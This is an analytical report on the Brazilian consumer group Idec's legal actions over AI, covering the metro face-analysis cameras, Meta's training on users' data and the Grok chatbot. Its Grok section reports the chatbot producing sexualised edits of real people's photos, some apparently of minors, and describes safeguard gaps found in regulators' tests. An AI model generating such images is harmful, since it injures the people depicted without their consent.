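# Idec's use of consumer law to govern artificial intelligence in Brazil

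## Idec, its funding and the laws it relies on

Idec, the Instituto de Defesa de Consumidores, is a Brazilian consumer association that treats harm from artificial intelligence as a breach of laws already in force. It bases most of its arguments on the Consumer Defense Code of 1990 (CDC) and the general data-protection law of 2018 (LGPD). While Congress has debated a dedicated AI bill, PL 2338/2023, Idec has used these laws against a metro operator whose cameras read passengers' faces, against Meta's use of personal data to train AI, and against the chatbot Grok and camera-equipped smart glasses.

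In these disputes and in its proposals for the bill, Idec relies on three ideas from existing law. Companies often need people's consent to use their data, suppliers may sell only safe products, and suppliers must pay for any harm their products cause. How widely these ideas apply depends partly on the statutes and partly on practical matters, such as what Idec can afford to do and what the authorities it turns to can order.

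### A private association

Marilena Lazzarini directed Procon-SP, the consumer agency of the state of São Paulo, from 1983 to 1986. In an interview that Idec published, she recalled that she and others in public agencies had come to think Brazil needed a consumer association outside government. They launched Idec at a museum in São Paulo on 21 July 1987, soon after the country returned to civilian rule. The CDC did not yet exist, and Idec campaigned for it.

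The association's registered name is still Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor. Idec explained that it dropped "Brasileiro" from its public name partly because the word made people think it was a public body. Idec has no public powers and cannot inspect or fine companies or force them to hand over documents.

Idec is a non-profit association. Under Brazil's Civil Code, the members' general assembly of any association can remove its administrators and amend its statutes. Idec has three councils below the assembly. Its annual report, *Relatório de atividades* (2023), lists a governing council of eight, with Diogo Coutinho as president and Lazzarini among its members; a fiscal council of five; and an advisory council of 18, including the consumer-law scholar Cláudia Lima Marques. Carlota Aquino was then executive director. By its 37th anniversary in 2024, Idec was using that title for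 Igor Britto, a lawyer who had previously run its institutional relations. About 80 people worked there at the end of 2023, counting interns and contractors. Work on AI falls mainly to the programme on connectivity, telecommunications and digital rights. Other programmes cover food, health, energy, transport and financial services.

In *Uma perspectiva pós-colonial sobre organizações consumeristas no Brasil*, Hemais (2018) examined Procon-SP and the associations Idec and Proteste, and argued that the consumer movement had adopted Eurocentric standards of consumer protection and made limited progress with them. The criticism predates most of Idec's work on AI, but part of it also applies to that work. When Idec (2022) wrote to the commission of jurists preparing an AI bill for the Senate, it took its account of high-risk systems largely from the European Commission and the European Parliament.

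### Who pays for Idec

Idec's policy is to take no money from companies, governments or political parties. It also refuses gifts from companies and buys the products it tests in ordinary shops without warning the seller. Its audited income for 2023 was almost R$29 million, 19% more than the year before.

| Source of income | 2022 (R$ million) | 2023 (R$ million) | Share of 2023 income |
|---|---|---|---|
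| Projects | 17.81 | 22.20 | 76.6% |
| Members' contributions | 1.63 | 1.58 | 5.5% |
| Other donations from individuals | 2.96 | 2.90 | 10.0% |
| Financial income | 1.82 | 2.25 | 7.8% |
| Estimated value of volunteer work | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Total | 24.37 | 28.97 | 100% |

Members' contributions made up about a twentieth of Idec's income and fell slightly in a year when project money grew by a quarter. On these figures, members no longer pay for most of Idec's work, although people often describe consumer associations as maintained by their members.

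There is better support for a weaker version of the claim, that individuals pay for much of what Idec's project funding does not cover. Idec spent all its project income on projects. Everything else, including core salaries and the office, had to come from the remaining R$6.8 million, and members and other individual donors supplied two thirds of that. This could matter for litigation, where a case may outlast any grant, although the accounts do not show how Idec pays for its lawyers.

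They also give project income as a single figure, so the share from foundations is unclear. Foundations and international bodies presumably supply most of this income, given whose money Idec refuses. Idec defends its independence by pointing to the money it turns down. That is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that a bank or a technology company might be buying its silence, but a weaker answer to the question of who sets its agenda, because a foundation that funds one project and not another has some say in what Idec works on.

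### What the two statutes require

Under the CDC, a consumer is any person or company that acquires or uses a product or service as its final recipient. A supplier is anyone, Brazilian or foreign, who makes, imports or sells products or provides services for payment. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for questions of federal statute, held in 2012, in a case about Google's search engine, that indirect earnings count as payment. The CDC can therefore apply to AI services that are free to the user, as many are.

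The Code also covers people who haven't bought or used anything. Victims of a defective product and anyone exposed to a commercial practice count as consumers. Lawyers call them consumers by equivalence. The category suits AI well because the people a system films, scores or depicts are often not its customers.

Brazilian law presumes that the consumer is the weaker party. The supplier knows how the product works, writes the contract, and can usually bear the cost of a dispute more easily. Several rules follow from this presumption. Suppliers must give clear information about a product's characteristics, price and risks. They may not engage in abusive practices, such as demanding a manifestly excessive advantage. They are generally strictly liable for harm caused by defects, so the victim need not prove fault. A judge may also shift the burden of proof to the supplier if the consumer's claim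 is plausible or the consumer is poorly placed to prove it. This last rule may be the most useful to someone trying to show what happened inside a proprietary algorithm.

The LGPD applies to the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A controller needs a legal ground for each use. One ground is consent, which the controller must be able to prove it obtained. Another is legitimate interest, which allows use without consent if the controller's purpose passes a balancing test against the rights of the people concerned. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as biometric and health data, which cannot be used on the ground of legitimate interest. Whatever the ground, the controller must state a specific purpose, collect no more data than that purpose requires, and be able to demonstrate compliance. People can also ask for a review of decisions made about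 them by a machine alone, and for the criteria behind those decisions.

In its 2022 submission, Idec argued that judges should read an AI law together with the CDC, the LGPD and other existing statutes. Some of the conclusions it drew from this are easy to accept. It cited Idec-supported research by Consumers International and the Mozilla Foundation showing that the dating app Tinder charged users different prices for the same subscription, mainly according to age. Hidden pricing of that kind is hard to reconcile with a duty to inform people clearly about price.

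Other conclusions depend on a broader reading of the text. Idec reasoned that, because the CDC requires full information, companies should not use AI to make decisions that affect consumers if nobody can explain those decisions. But the CDC requires information about a product or service, and a court could find that a company had met this duty by describing a system in general terms, without explaining each output.

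Idec litigates under existing statutes but does not think they are adequate for every technology. In the same submission, it asked legislators for a total ban on facial recognition, emotion recognition and similar remote biometric tools that permit mass surveillance, arguing that current law had no satisfactory way of containing the risks.

### Why sue for a group

According to Courthouse News' *In Brazil, a flood of consumer lawsuits* (2025), Brazilian courts had 84 million cases pending in 2023, with an average duration of four years and three months. About 7.2 million of them concerned consumer rights, 72% more than in 2020. Individuals can bring modest claims in small-claims courts free of charge, and many do. But Britto told the outlet that only 20% of people who have problems sue. He did not explain the figure, so it is best treated as an informed guess. Even if the true share were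 twice as high, most people with problems would still not sue.

The share is probably even lower with AI. A passenger who does not know that a camera has classified her face cannot complain about it, and if she finds out, her own loss may be too small to justify a case. The total harm to all passengers may still be considerable, and a public civil action can address it.

Prosecutors, public defenders, government bodies and associations may bring a collective action. An association must normally have existed for at least a year and have consumer protection among its stated purposes, but it does not need its members' authorisation for each case. It pays no court costs in advance, and if it loses, it owes the other side nothing unless it acted in bad faith. These exemptions make it possible for an organisation of Idec's size to sue a multinational.

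Early in the case, the judge can issue an interim order backed by a daily fine, and the final ruling can require the company to do something or stop doing it. The judge can also award collective moral damages, which go to a public fund rather than to the people affected. Where individuals have lost money, the court may declare the company liable in general terms and leave each victim to prove the amount. A victory benefits the whole group, including people who never heard of the case, and a case that fails for lack of evidence can be brought again with better evidence.

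The drawback is that these cases can take many years. In August 2023 a federal appeals court confirmed that the CDC prevails over other rules on air travel, in a case that Idec and other consumer bodies had brought over the flight chaos of 2006. Savers who lost money under the economic stabilisation plans of the late 1980s and early 1990s waited longer. In 2018 Idec began to administer a settlement with the banks, under which 7,791 of its members had claims. By the end of 2023 the banks had repaid R$141.8 million to the 58% who had completed the process. An AI product may go through several generations in far less time.

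Roberto Pfeiffer, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, told Courthouse News that collective suits generally succeed less often than individual ones, and that public prosecutors play the main role in them. He called Idec a serious institution but said that Brazilian groups cannot mobilise consumers or organise boycotts on the American scale. If he is right, Idec has fewer ways than its American counterparts to pressure a company during a long case.

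### The other routes

Idec can turn to the courts, Congress or four federal bodies. Senacon, the National Consumer Secretariat, is part of the Ministry of Justice and coordinates consumer protection. The ANPD enforces the LGPD. The MPF is the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and Cade is the competition authority.

| Route | Who decides | Possible result | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public civil action | A judge, then the appeal courts | Interim orders, daily fines, a duty to act or stop, damages | Yes, subject to appeal |
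| Complaint to Senacon | Senacon | Fines, suspension of a product or service, corrective advertising | Yes, but the company can go to court |
| Complaint to the ANPD | The ANPD's enforcement staff or board | Warnings, fines of up to 2% of Brazilian revenue (at most R$50 million per violation), deletion of data, a halt to processing | Yes, but the company can go to court |
| Complaint to the MPF | A prosecutor, who may then ask a judge to rule | Demands for documents, recommendations, a negotiated undertaking, a lawsuit | A recommendation is not; a signed undertaking is |
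| Complaint to Cade | Cade's tribunal, after an investigation | Interim measures, fines of up to 20% of revenue in the affected line of business, changes to conduct or structure | Yes, but the company can go to court |
| Submission to Congress | Deputies and senators | A change to a bill | No |

When an association complains to an authority, the authority decides whether to open a case and may delay or drop it. If it imposes a fine, the people who were harmed get none of the money. Consumer agencies such as Senacon can fine a company for breaking the CDC, but a consumer who wants money from an unwilling company usually has to go to court. Courthouse News's statement that Brazil's consumer agencies lack coercive power makes sense if it refers to compensation.

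Cade is the least suited of the four to a complaint about AI. It protects competition, so Idec would have to show that a company was abusing market power or colluding with rivals, and harm to users alone would not be enough.

The same conduct can fall under several authorities at once. When WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy in January 2021 that allowed it to share more data with other companies in its group, the ANPD and the MPF both investigated. That May, they joined Senacon and Cade in a non-binding recommendation that WhatsApp postpone the change. Idec prompted Senacon to look into pharmacies that asked customers for their taxpayer number and biometric data, and later wrote to the ANPD and São Paulo's public defenders about the taxpayer numbers.

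Idec rarely starts a lawsuit. In 2023 it had 425 cases under way, most of them from earlier years, and filed only one new one. It also sent two formal complaints to prosecutors and other authorities, and took part in 290 meetings, events and hearings with the executive and the legislature. A meeting takes far less work than a lawsuit, so these counts are a poor guide to how Idec divided its effort. Sometimes it writes directly to companies, as it did in 2023 to two telephone operators, two banks and the online marketplace Mercado Livre, all of which required customers to have their faces scanned to use certain services.

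Idec seems dissatisfied with the present arrangements. In October 2026, when debt defaults in Brazil were at a record high, it proposed that the country create a new consumer protection body (Rodrigues, 2026, *Com inadimplência recorde no Brasil, Idec propõe criação de novo órgão*).

### The ANPD's new role

The ANPD has changed more than the other authorities. It began as a small office attached to the Presidency and could not impose penalties under the LGPD until August 2021. In 2022 it became an autonomous federal body. Idec published a technical note in 2023 on how the ANPD was investigating and punishing breaches. A provisional measure of September 2025, which Congress later turned into law, changed the ANPD from an authority to an agency, placing it in the same category as Brazil's telecommunications and energy regulators.

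Decrees issued in 2026 then made the ANPD supervisor under the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users and providers. The agency's remit now extends well beyond personal data. *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil* (Panho, 2026) reported in August that the ANPD had suspended live streams on the chat platform Discord and would now check whether other platforms and AI tools, including WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and ChatGPT, were obeying the Marco Civil.

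This gives Idec a second basis for complaining to the ANPD, which may now take up a complaint about a chatbot or a social network even if nobody can show that personal data was misused. But the agency does not enforce the CDC, so claims that an AI product is unsafe or that its maker misled buyers still go to Senacon or a judge.

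## Consent in the metro camera and Meta training cases

### ViaQuatro's cameras

In 2018 ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed interactive doors with advertising screens and cameras at some of its stations. Software examined the faces of people near the screens and estimated their gender, age and emotional reaction, so that ViaQuatro could tailor its advertisements. The company did not tell passengers or ask their permission.

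Idec filed a public civil action the same year. It asked the court to stop the collection, to require express consent if ViaQuatro wanted to resume it, and to award at least R$100 million in collective damages, a figure it related to the company's revenue and profit. Public prosecutors supported an interim order against the collection, and the judge granted one. São Paulo's public defenders later joined the case.

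The LGPD became law in August 2018 but did not take effect until September 2020, so Idec could not simply accuse ViaQuatro of breaking it. The CDC provided much of the legal basis instead. According to *IDEC vs. Via Quatro*, a case summary from Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression, Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição ruled in May 2021 that ViaQuatro had violated passengers' right to clear information by never warning them that it was capturing their images. She also ruled that it had violated their right to control the use of their image.

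The judge took the requirement of clear and specific consent from the LGPD's rules on sensitive data. The LGPD came into force while the case was under way, and she applied it to the part of her ruling that concerned future conduct. Under the CDC alone, a clear sign beside each screen might have been enough, because a duty to inform is weaker than a duty to obtain consent.

ViaQuatro argued that it identified nobody. It said that its doors detected faces without recognising them, sorted them by expression, gender and body type, stored nothing and produced only statistics. The distinction between detecting and recognising faces has some basis in the LGPD, which treats biometric data as sensitive when it is linked to a person. Statistics such as the number of women who smiled at an advertisement are not obviously linked to anyone.

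The judge rejected the defence because ViaQuatro had not proved what happened to the information its equipment collected. Global Freedom of Expression reads the ruling as requiring consent for any face recognition or face detection software, which may be too broad. An operator that could prove its cameras discarded every image immediately would have a better case than ViaQuatro had. It would still have to tell passengers about the cameras, because the CDC's duty to inform does not depend on whether the company can identify anyone.

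The final order barred ViaQuatro from capturing images, sounds or other personal data without prior consent. It is hard to see how a metro operator could obtain consent from everyone who walks past a screen, so in practice the order came close to a ban.

The judge awarded R$100,000, a thousandth of what Idec had sought, on grounds of reasonableness and proportionality. Both sides appealed. On 10 May 2023 the São Paulo Court of Justice ruled against ViaQuatro again and raised the sum to R$500,000, which ViaQuatro could still appeal. Idec (2023) called the decision a real victory for consumers. The new sum was half of one per cent of the original claim and is unlikely to worry a company of ViaQuatro's size. Any deterrent effect probably came from the loss of the advertising system.

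In 2022 Idec joined public defenders and other organisations in a second lawsuit, against the state-owned company that runs several other metro lines. The company was installing a camera system capable of face recognition. An interim order stopped it from using face recognition but let it go on installing the cameras, so it could start recognising faces if a court later lifted the order.

### Idec's view of the ANPD

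The ViaQuatro case took almost five years to reach an appeal ruling. A complaint to the ANPD could be faster, but Idec had little confidence in the agency. In August 2023, *Nota técnica sobre a atuação investigatória e sancionatória da ANPD* (Marcon, Leite and colleagues, 2023), by four members of Idec's digital rights programme, reviewed the ANPD's enforcement record. Since October 2021 the agency had opened 16 inspections covering 27 institutions, and eight proceedings that could end in a penalty. Seven of these proceedings were against public bodies, although Idec thought that private companies did far more harm.

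The ANPD had imposed its first fine only a month earlier, charging R$14,400 to a small telemarketing company that had offered election candidates a list of voters' WhatsApp contacts. Marcon and colleagues also objected to the secrecy of the ANPD's proceedings. The agency's president had said that naming the organisations under investigation would amount to punishing them early, and the agency published the list of penalty cases only after this remark drew criticism.

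The review's harshest criticism concerned WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy. The ANPD said it had lacked the power to impose penalties at the time and had corrected the problems by talking to the company. Idec considered this insufficient and pointed to European regulators, who had fined Meta more than €350 million in one case.

Some of this criticism was premature. As the review acknowledged, the ANPD had no rules for calculating fines until February 2023, so Idec was judging only about six months of full enforcement. The record has also changed since then, because in August 2026 the ANPD (2026) fined TikTok R$153.7 million over its handling of children's and adolescents' data, more than 10,000 times the first fine. But Idec had no such precedent when it complained about Meta in 2024.

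### The complaint about Meta

On 4 June 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, told users in the European Union and the United Kingdom that from 26 June it would use their public posts to train AI. The Austrian privacy group Noyb complained to 11 national authorities, and Meta suspended the plan in the EU after reaching an understanding with the Irish regulator. Meta did not notify Brazilian users, who learned of the change mainly from the press and social media.

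On 26 June, Idec sent the ANPD, Senacon and Cade a complaint titled *Utilização compulsória de dados de consumidores para treinamento de inteligência artificial* (2024). It first argued that people who use Facebook or Instagram for free are consumers, in line with the Superior Court of Justice's 2012 ruling on indirect earnings.

Idec cited a later decision of the same court, REsp 1.444.008 of 2016, about a website that helped people search for products. The court confirmed that a free online service can fall under the CDC, but held that the search provider was not liable for defective goods or broken contracts because it had played no part in the sales. That limit matters less for Idec's complaint, which concerned Meta's own conduct rather than sales by other companies. The precedent establishes only that the CDC applies, so Idec needed other arguments to show that Meta had broken it.

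Idec argued that new terms do not bind consumers who had no chance to learn about them beforehand, a rule in Article 46 of the CDC. On the facts, this was probably its strongest point, because Meta had sent Europeans emails and app notifications and could have done the same for Brazilians. But a company that relies on legitimate interest does not need a contract with the user, so it can concede that nobody agreed to its new policy. Idec also invoked the LGPD's transparency rule, which applies with or without a contract. Meta could satisfy both rules by giving proper notice, and then continue training.

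### Does legitimate interest cover training?

To stop the training altogether, Idec had to show that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest, the legal ground given in its privacy policy. The complaint broke the legal test for this ground into four steps. First, the controller must have a lawful purpose tied to a concrete situation. Second, it must use as little data as possible and consider whether another legal ground would be more suitable. Third, the use must respect people's legitimate expectations and fundamental rights. Fourth, the controller must put safeguards in place.

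Idec argued that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest at all. Legitimate interest cannot justify the use of sensitive data, and Idec considered it evident that users' photographs contained biometric data, which is sensitive. The claim about photographs is doubtful. The LGPD does not define biometric data, and the European regulation that inspired the law treats a photograph as biometric only when someone processes it by technical means that can uniquely identify a person. On that reading, an ordinary holiday picture is personal data but not sensitive data, and training an image generator on it would not necessarily change this. In a later document on the chatbot Grok, the ANPD described photographs and audio files as personal data, which leaves open whether they are also sensitive.

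The ANPD reached a similar conclusion about Meta for a different reason. As Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains, the agency reasoned that posts, images and videos may be sensitive because they can reveal a person's politics, religion or sexuality. This reasoning avoids the dispute over biometrics, but almost any large collection of posts will reveal such things about somebody. Applying it strictly would therefore rule out legitimate interest as a legal basis for nearly all training on social media.

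Idec's most original argument was that training a model is a means and not an end, so a company that says only that it will use data "to develop and improve AI" has not stated a purpose. It also complained that Meta had not said which model it was training or what users would gain. The criticism of Meta's wording is fair, but Meta could answer it by naming a product, such as an assistant that responds to questions in Portuguese. If that were still too vague, Idec's objection would also rule out consent, because the LGPD requires a specific purpose for consent as well as for legitimate interest.

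The argument from expectations is more persuasive. People joined Facebook and Instagram to communicate with friends and family, and many of their posts were years old. The ANPD agreed that these users could not reasonably have expected Meta to train AI on those posts. A notice can change what people expect of their future posts, but it does little to change what they expected when they shared a photograph in 2012.

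Idec also argued that generative AI was unconnected with Meta's existing activities because the company did not yet offer it to Brazilian users. This argument seems weaker, since Meta was already developing the technology and Idec itself acknowledged that social networks use AI to select and moderate content.

Idec observed that Meta had described no safeguards for children or for people whose data it collected from elsewhere on the internet. Earlier that month, Human Rights Watch had reported that developers were using photographs of Brazilian children to train AI tools.

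### Objecting, and getting nothing in return

Meta allowed people to object, but Idec counted nine steps to do so, ending with a form that asked them to justify their request. Confirmation was automatic, so the justification seemed to serve only to put people off. The ANPD's staff counted eight steps to reach the form and also thought the process too difficult. Idec thought Meta should have asked for permission first.

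Finally, Idec argued that taking people's data without giving anything in return was an abusive practice under the CDC, because it gave Meta a manifestly excessive advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that free users are consumers. If Meta's earnings from its users count as payment for the social network, those users get the social network in return for their data. Idec's best answer is that the original exchange covered a social network and its advertising, and Meta was now using the same data to build a different business without offering anything more. The complaint made this point but did not explain how an authority should decide when an advantage becomes excessive.

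Idec also compared Meta's conduct to sending customers a service they had not ordered, which the CDC forbids. This comparison is hard to reconcile with Idec's complaint that Brazilians could not yet use the AI in question.

The complaint to Cade relied on competition law. Idec argued that probably no other company had as much personal data for training as Meta, so its use of that data would raise barriers for new entrants. This argument is less convincing because OpenAI and Anthropic have built leading models without a social network.

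### The suspension and its terms

On 2 July 2024, six days after Idec filed, the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using personal data to train generative AI in Brazil. The agency's board adopted the reasoning of director Miriam Wimmer and found likely breaches of the LGPD in Meta's reliance on legitimate interest, its lack of transparency, the obstacles to objecting and its treatment of children's data. The law firm Campos Thomaz (2024) noted that the order also protected people who did not use Meta's platforms.

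Meta faced a fine of R$50,000 for each day of non-compliance, or about R$18 million for a full year, which is a trivial sum for the company. Meta still complied with the order, and Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reported that the company had also suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil that July.

Meta insisted that its policy complied with Brazilian law and that people could already opt out. According to VCPOST's *Brazil Orders Meta to Cease Using Personal Data for AI Training* (2024), the company also said the order would hold back innovation and competition and delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians.

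Ronaldo Lemos, of the Institute of Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, made a different objection, telling Fortune (2024) that the ANPD had punished Meta for being more open than its competitors and that other companies would very likely become less transparent as a result. That incentive is real, since a regulator can more easily act against a company that publishes what it does. But Meta had been much less open with Brazilians than with Europeans, which was one of the ANPD's reasons for stopping it.

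Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider the suspension. On 10 July the ANPD's board upheld it because Meta had promised improvements without saying when it would make them. The board gave Meta five more working days to prove that it had stopped the training. Meta then submitted a detailed plan, and on 30 August the board let it resume training on adults' data.

| Issue | Idec's request | ANPD's position in July 2024 | ANPD's terms from 30 August 2024 |
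|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' data | Opt-in consent before any training | No training | Training allowed unless the person objects |
| Notice | Clear notice to consumers | Meta's notice inadequate | Emails and app notifications at least 30 days in advance |
| Objecting | An easier way to object | Eight steps too many | A form that takes fewer clicks, open to non-users too |
| Data of under-18s | Special protection | No training | Still no training |
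| Legitimate interest | Not valid for training | Probably not valid | Undecided |

Idec won better notice and an easier way to object, but not opt-in consent, which would have affected Meta most. Few people change a default setting, so the choice between opt-in and opt-out largely determines how much data a company gets. The ANPD also accepted Meta's promises to replace identifying details with pseudonyms before training and to guard against attempts to re-identify people.

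The August decision did not make clear whether Meta had used Brazilians' data before the suspension, or what would happen to any data it had used. Idec had warned that the training was already under way and that the harm might be irreversible, so the suspension may have come too late to prevent it.

The ANPD left the validity of legitimate interest to its main inspection, and does not appear to have ruled on it by late 2026. Opt-in consent might protect people less than Idec hoped. Pires (2026) reports in *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos para treinamento* that in November 2026 a Brazilian court suspended a standard contract term that required social media users to let Meta collect data if they wanted to keep using their accounts. The injunction protects news outlets linked to three press associations, not ordinary users, according to Executive Digest's *Justiça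 brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA* (2026). But Meta could present individuals with a similar choice. Idec asked for consent that was free as well as express, and users are not very free to refuse if they would lose years of photographs and contacts.

### How much did Idec cause?

Idec has claimed that its complaint led to the July suspension, and a column in the legal publication Migalhas also credits it. The timing makes this plausible, but on 19 June, a week before Idec filed, the ANPD had already told the fact-checking outlet Aos Fatos that it would question Meta about the lack of notice to Brazilians. The Future of Privacy Forum says the ANPD opened the inspection on its own initiative.

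A staff note by the ANPD (2025) partly supports Idec's claim. It records the claim and confirms that the ANPD received the complaint, but does not state outright that the complaint led to the inspection. When discussing whether Idec could take part in the inspection, however, the staff treated the case as one that might have resulted from Idec's complaint. The file numbers also suggest that the complaint came first, since the ANPD registered it as number 4470 of 2024 and the inspection as number 4509.

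Idec most likely hastened or strengthened action the ANPD would have taken anyway. Before the complaint, the ANPD had promised only to ask questions. Idec asked for an immediate suspension and gave legal arguments for it. Noyb had already made several of these arguments in Europe, and Idec adapted its diagram of the nine steps from Noyb's. The ANPD could have found the same material without Idec's help, though perhaps not as quickly.

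Idec had less opportunity to influence the inspection that followed. It applied to take part, and in March 2025 the ANPD's staff proposed general rules for such requests. They saw no objection to admitting an organisation that had made the original complaint, but said that nobody had a right to take part. An admitted organisation could normally make one submission, within 40 working days, and would see only the case's public documents.

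## Product safety in the Grok and smart glasses complaints

Consent rules do little for a woman whose photograph a stranger has given to a chatbot, because nobody asked her to accept any terms and she may have no account with the company. The CDC's safety rules suit her case better, since they apply to what a company puts on the market regardless of who is harmed. In January 2026, three federal authorities applied them to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In August, Idec used them against Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a camera in the frame.

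### Defects and bystanders

Under Article 12 of the CDC, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people may legitimately expect. A judge considers how the supplier presented the product, what uses and risks could reasonably have been expected, and when it went on sale. A product is not defective merely because a better one has since gone on sale. Article 14 sets almost the same test for services, which probably include chatbots.

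Article 17 treats everyone injured in an accident caused by a defect as a consumer by equivalence. In 2012 the Superior Court of Justice applied the rule to a victim on the ground in an airliner crash. Someone harmed by another person's AI tool can therefore rely on strict liability and ask the judge to shift the burden of proof, just as a buyer could.

It is less clear that "safety" includes privacy and reputation, since the usual examples of defects are exploding bottles and failing brakes. The broader reading is plausible, though, because the CDC also guarantees the prevention of moral harm, and because sexual humiliation can injure a person's mental health.

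### Idec's complaint about Grok

Around the start of 2026, X users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and Grok posted the results as public replies. Idec later translated into Portuguese a study of these images by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. *Grok sem limites* covered 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 gave similar proportions.

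About 53% of the images showed people in underwear, bikinis or other scanty clothing, and four fifths of these people appeared to be women. About 2% showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, and 30 of these images showed scantily dressed girls or young women. The study did not measure how many of the people depicted had agreed. Almost all of a separate sample of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. This is only a rough sign that users were mostly altering pictures of other people, because many of the posts asked ordinary questions.

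On 12 January Idec asked a federal committee on children's rights online to suspend Grok. On 14 January it complained to the ANPD and asked for the immediate suspension of all Grok functions that used real people's data, including for training. According to the Radioagência story *Grok and X to be Investigated in Brazil*, Idec researcher Julia Abad also called for automatic blocks on commands that sexualise people, limits on the use of children's images and faster reporting channels. Idec added that Grok had no privacy policy in Portuguese.

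Idec's introduction to the translated study treats the case as a breach of the consumer relationship between X and its users, and as a misuse of the personal data of the people depicted. It was mostly the authorities who argued that Grok was unsafe for people who did not use it.

### The joint recommendation

On 20 January the MPF, Senacon and ANPD sent X a non-binding joint recommendation. They reasoned that X was a supplier under the CDC because it offered Grok as part of an organised business, and that it was not a neutral supplier because it set the network's rules and decided which posts people saw.

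X's most obvious defence was Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, which made platforms liable for other people's posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them. The authorities thought it highly questionable that this immunity applied, because X's own tool made the image after a user typed the command, which made X a co-author and not a mere intermediary. Their fallback was a 2025 Supreme Federal Court ruling that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional and that platforms must take care to prevent the mass circulation of content that constitutes serious crimes against women and children. Under that ruling, a platform that systematically fails to do so can be liable without a court order.

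It is more reasonable to call X a co-author of Grok's images than to call the maker of an image editor the co-author of a forgery, which nobody does. A forger using an ordinary editor does most of the editing and the maker never learns of it, whereas a Grok user supplied a few words, X's system did the rest, and X could have refused each request.

The authorities also cited X's own rules, which prohibited sexual images made without consent, including those that put someone's face on another person's naked body. They argued that by tolerating a tool that made such images, X was failing to provide what its terms offered, which could amount to misleading advertising. This argument seems weak, because the rules mainly govern how users behave and few people read them as advertising. The rules are better evidence of what safety people could legitimately expect. In a technical note issued the same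 day, the ANPD (2026) made a similar argument under the LGPD. It pointed out that the rules dated from 2019 and 2020, before Grok existed, and that app stores rated the Grok app as suitable for 12-year-olds.

The recommendation stated that a service that lets people sexualise images of others without consent violates Articles 6, 8 and 10 of the CDC, which protect health and safety, and that suppliers must prevent harm as well as compensate for it. It did not explain why harm to someone's image is a safety matter, and it did not cite Article 17, so the status of victims who had never used X remained unresolved under the CDC. The ANPD's note addressed these victims under the LGPD instead. It classed a synthetic image of an identifiable person as personal data, so generating one requires a legal ground whether or not that person uses X.

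| Issue | Requested by Idec | Recommended to X | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions using real people's data | Immediate suspension | No suspension, but no sexualised output showing children, or adults without their authorisation | At once, with confirmation by 27 January |
| Training on real people's data | A halt | Not covered | None |
| Images already on X | No specific request reported | Procedures to find, review and delete them | 30 days |
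| Offending accounts | No specific request reported | Permanent suspension, with monthly reports | Reports from the end of February |
| Complaints from victims | Fast reporting channels | An accessible and effective mechanism | Timetable by 27 January |
| Risk assessment | No specific request reported | A data-protection impact assessment of image, video and audio generation | Timetable by 27 January |

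Indonesia and Malaysia had already restricted access to Grok, so Idec's main request was not extreme. The Brazilian authorities chose a narrower remedy, which let people edit pictures for harmless purposes but depended on X's ability to identify harmful requests. In a separate inspection, the ANPD was already examining the use of X users' data to train Grok, which may explain why the recommendation did not cover training.

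### Failed tests and new orders

On 14 January, the day of Idec's complaint, X announced that it had changed Grok to prevent the sexualised editing of real people's images and that it would restrict image creation and editing to paying accounts. The joint recommendation stated that these measures were insufficient when the ANPD tested them.

ANPD staff ran limited tests of Grok between 9 and 16 January, using free versions on two websites. They used photographs of a colleague and no images of children. Grok blurred the results when staff asked for nude pictures without supplying a photograph, and it refused to remove the blur. When they uploaded real photographs, it changed the person's clothes and placed the person in an intimate, sexualised setting.

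This shows that the safeguards had a serious gap. It is weaker evidence about the fixes of 14 January, because testing began five days earlier and the ANPD's note does not date each result. The note's evidence for the period after the announcement comes from journalists, who found that Grok Imagine, Grok's image and video tool, could still produce such content.

The authorities acted again on 11 February. X said it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts, but checks found that users could still generate sexualised deepfakes, according to AFP's *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The ANPD and Senacon ordered X to stop this immediately in every version of Grok. They gave the company five business days to prove that its corrections worked, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's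 Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). The MPF required monthly reports with figures on removals and suspensions. All three threatened further action, including fines.

X does not appear to have faced a fine or court ruling over Grok in Brazil by late 2026. But the ANPD opened an administrative proceeding on possible breaches of the LGPD, according to IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil*. The agency can impose large penalties when it finishes a case, as it did with TikTok in August.

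The ANPD has since looked beyond X to the whole industry and begun monitoring how AI providers, apps and app stores prevent people from making intimate images of others without permission. This is partly to prepare for duties under one of the 2026 decrees on the Marco Civil. On 27 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reported that the ANPD, the Ministry of Justice and the Federal Police were checking platforms' safeguards amid a rise in reports of child sexual exploitation.

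### Idec's share of the credit

When Idec announced the January recommendation, it said in the headline that authorities had acted after its complaint. They had, but Idec was one of several complainants. The federal deputy Erika Hilton complained to the ANPD on the same day as Idec. The children's rights group Instituto Alana followed on 16 January, and the Presidency's digital policy office also complained.

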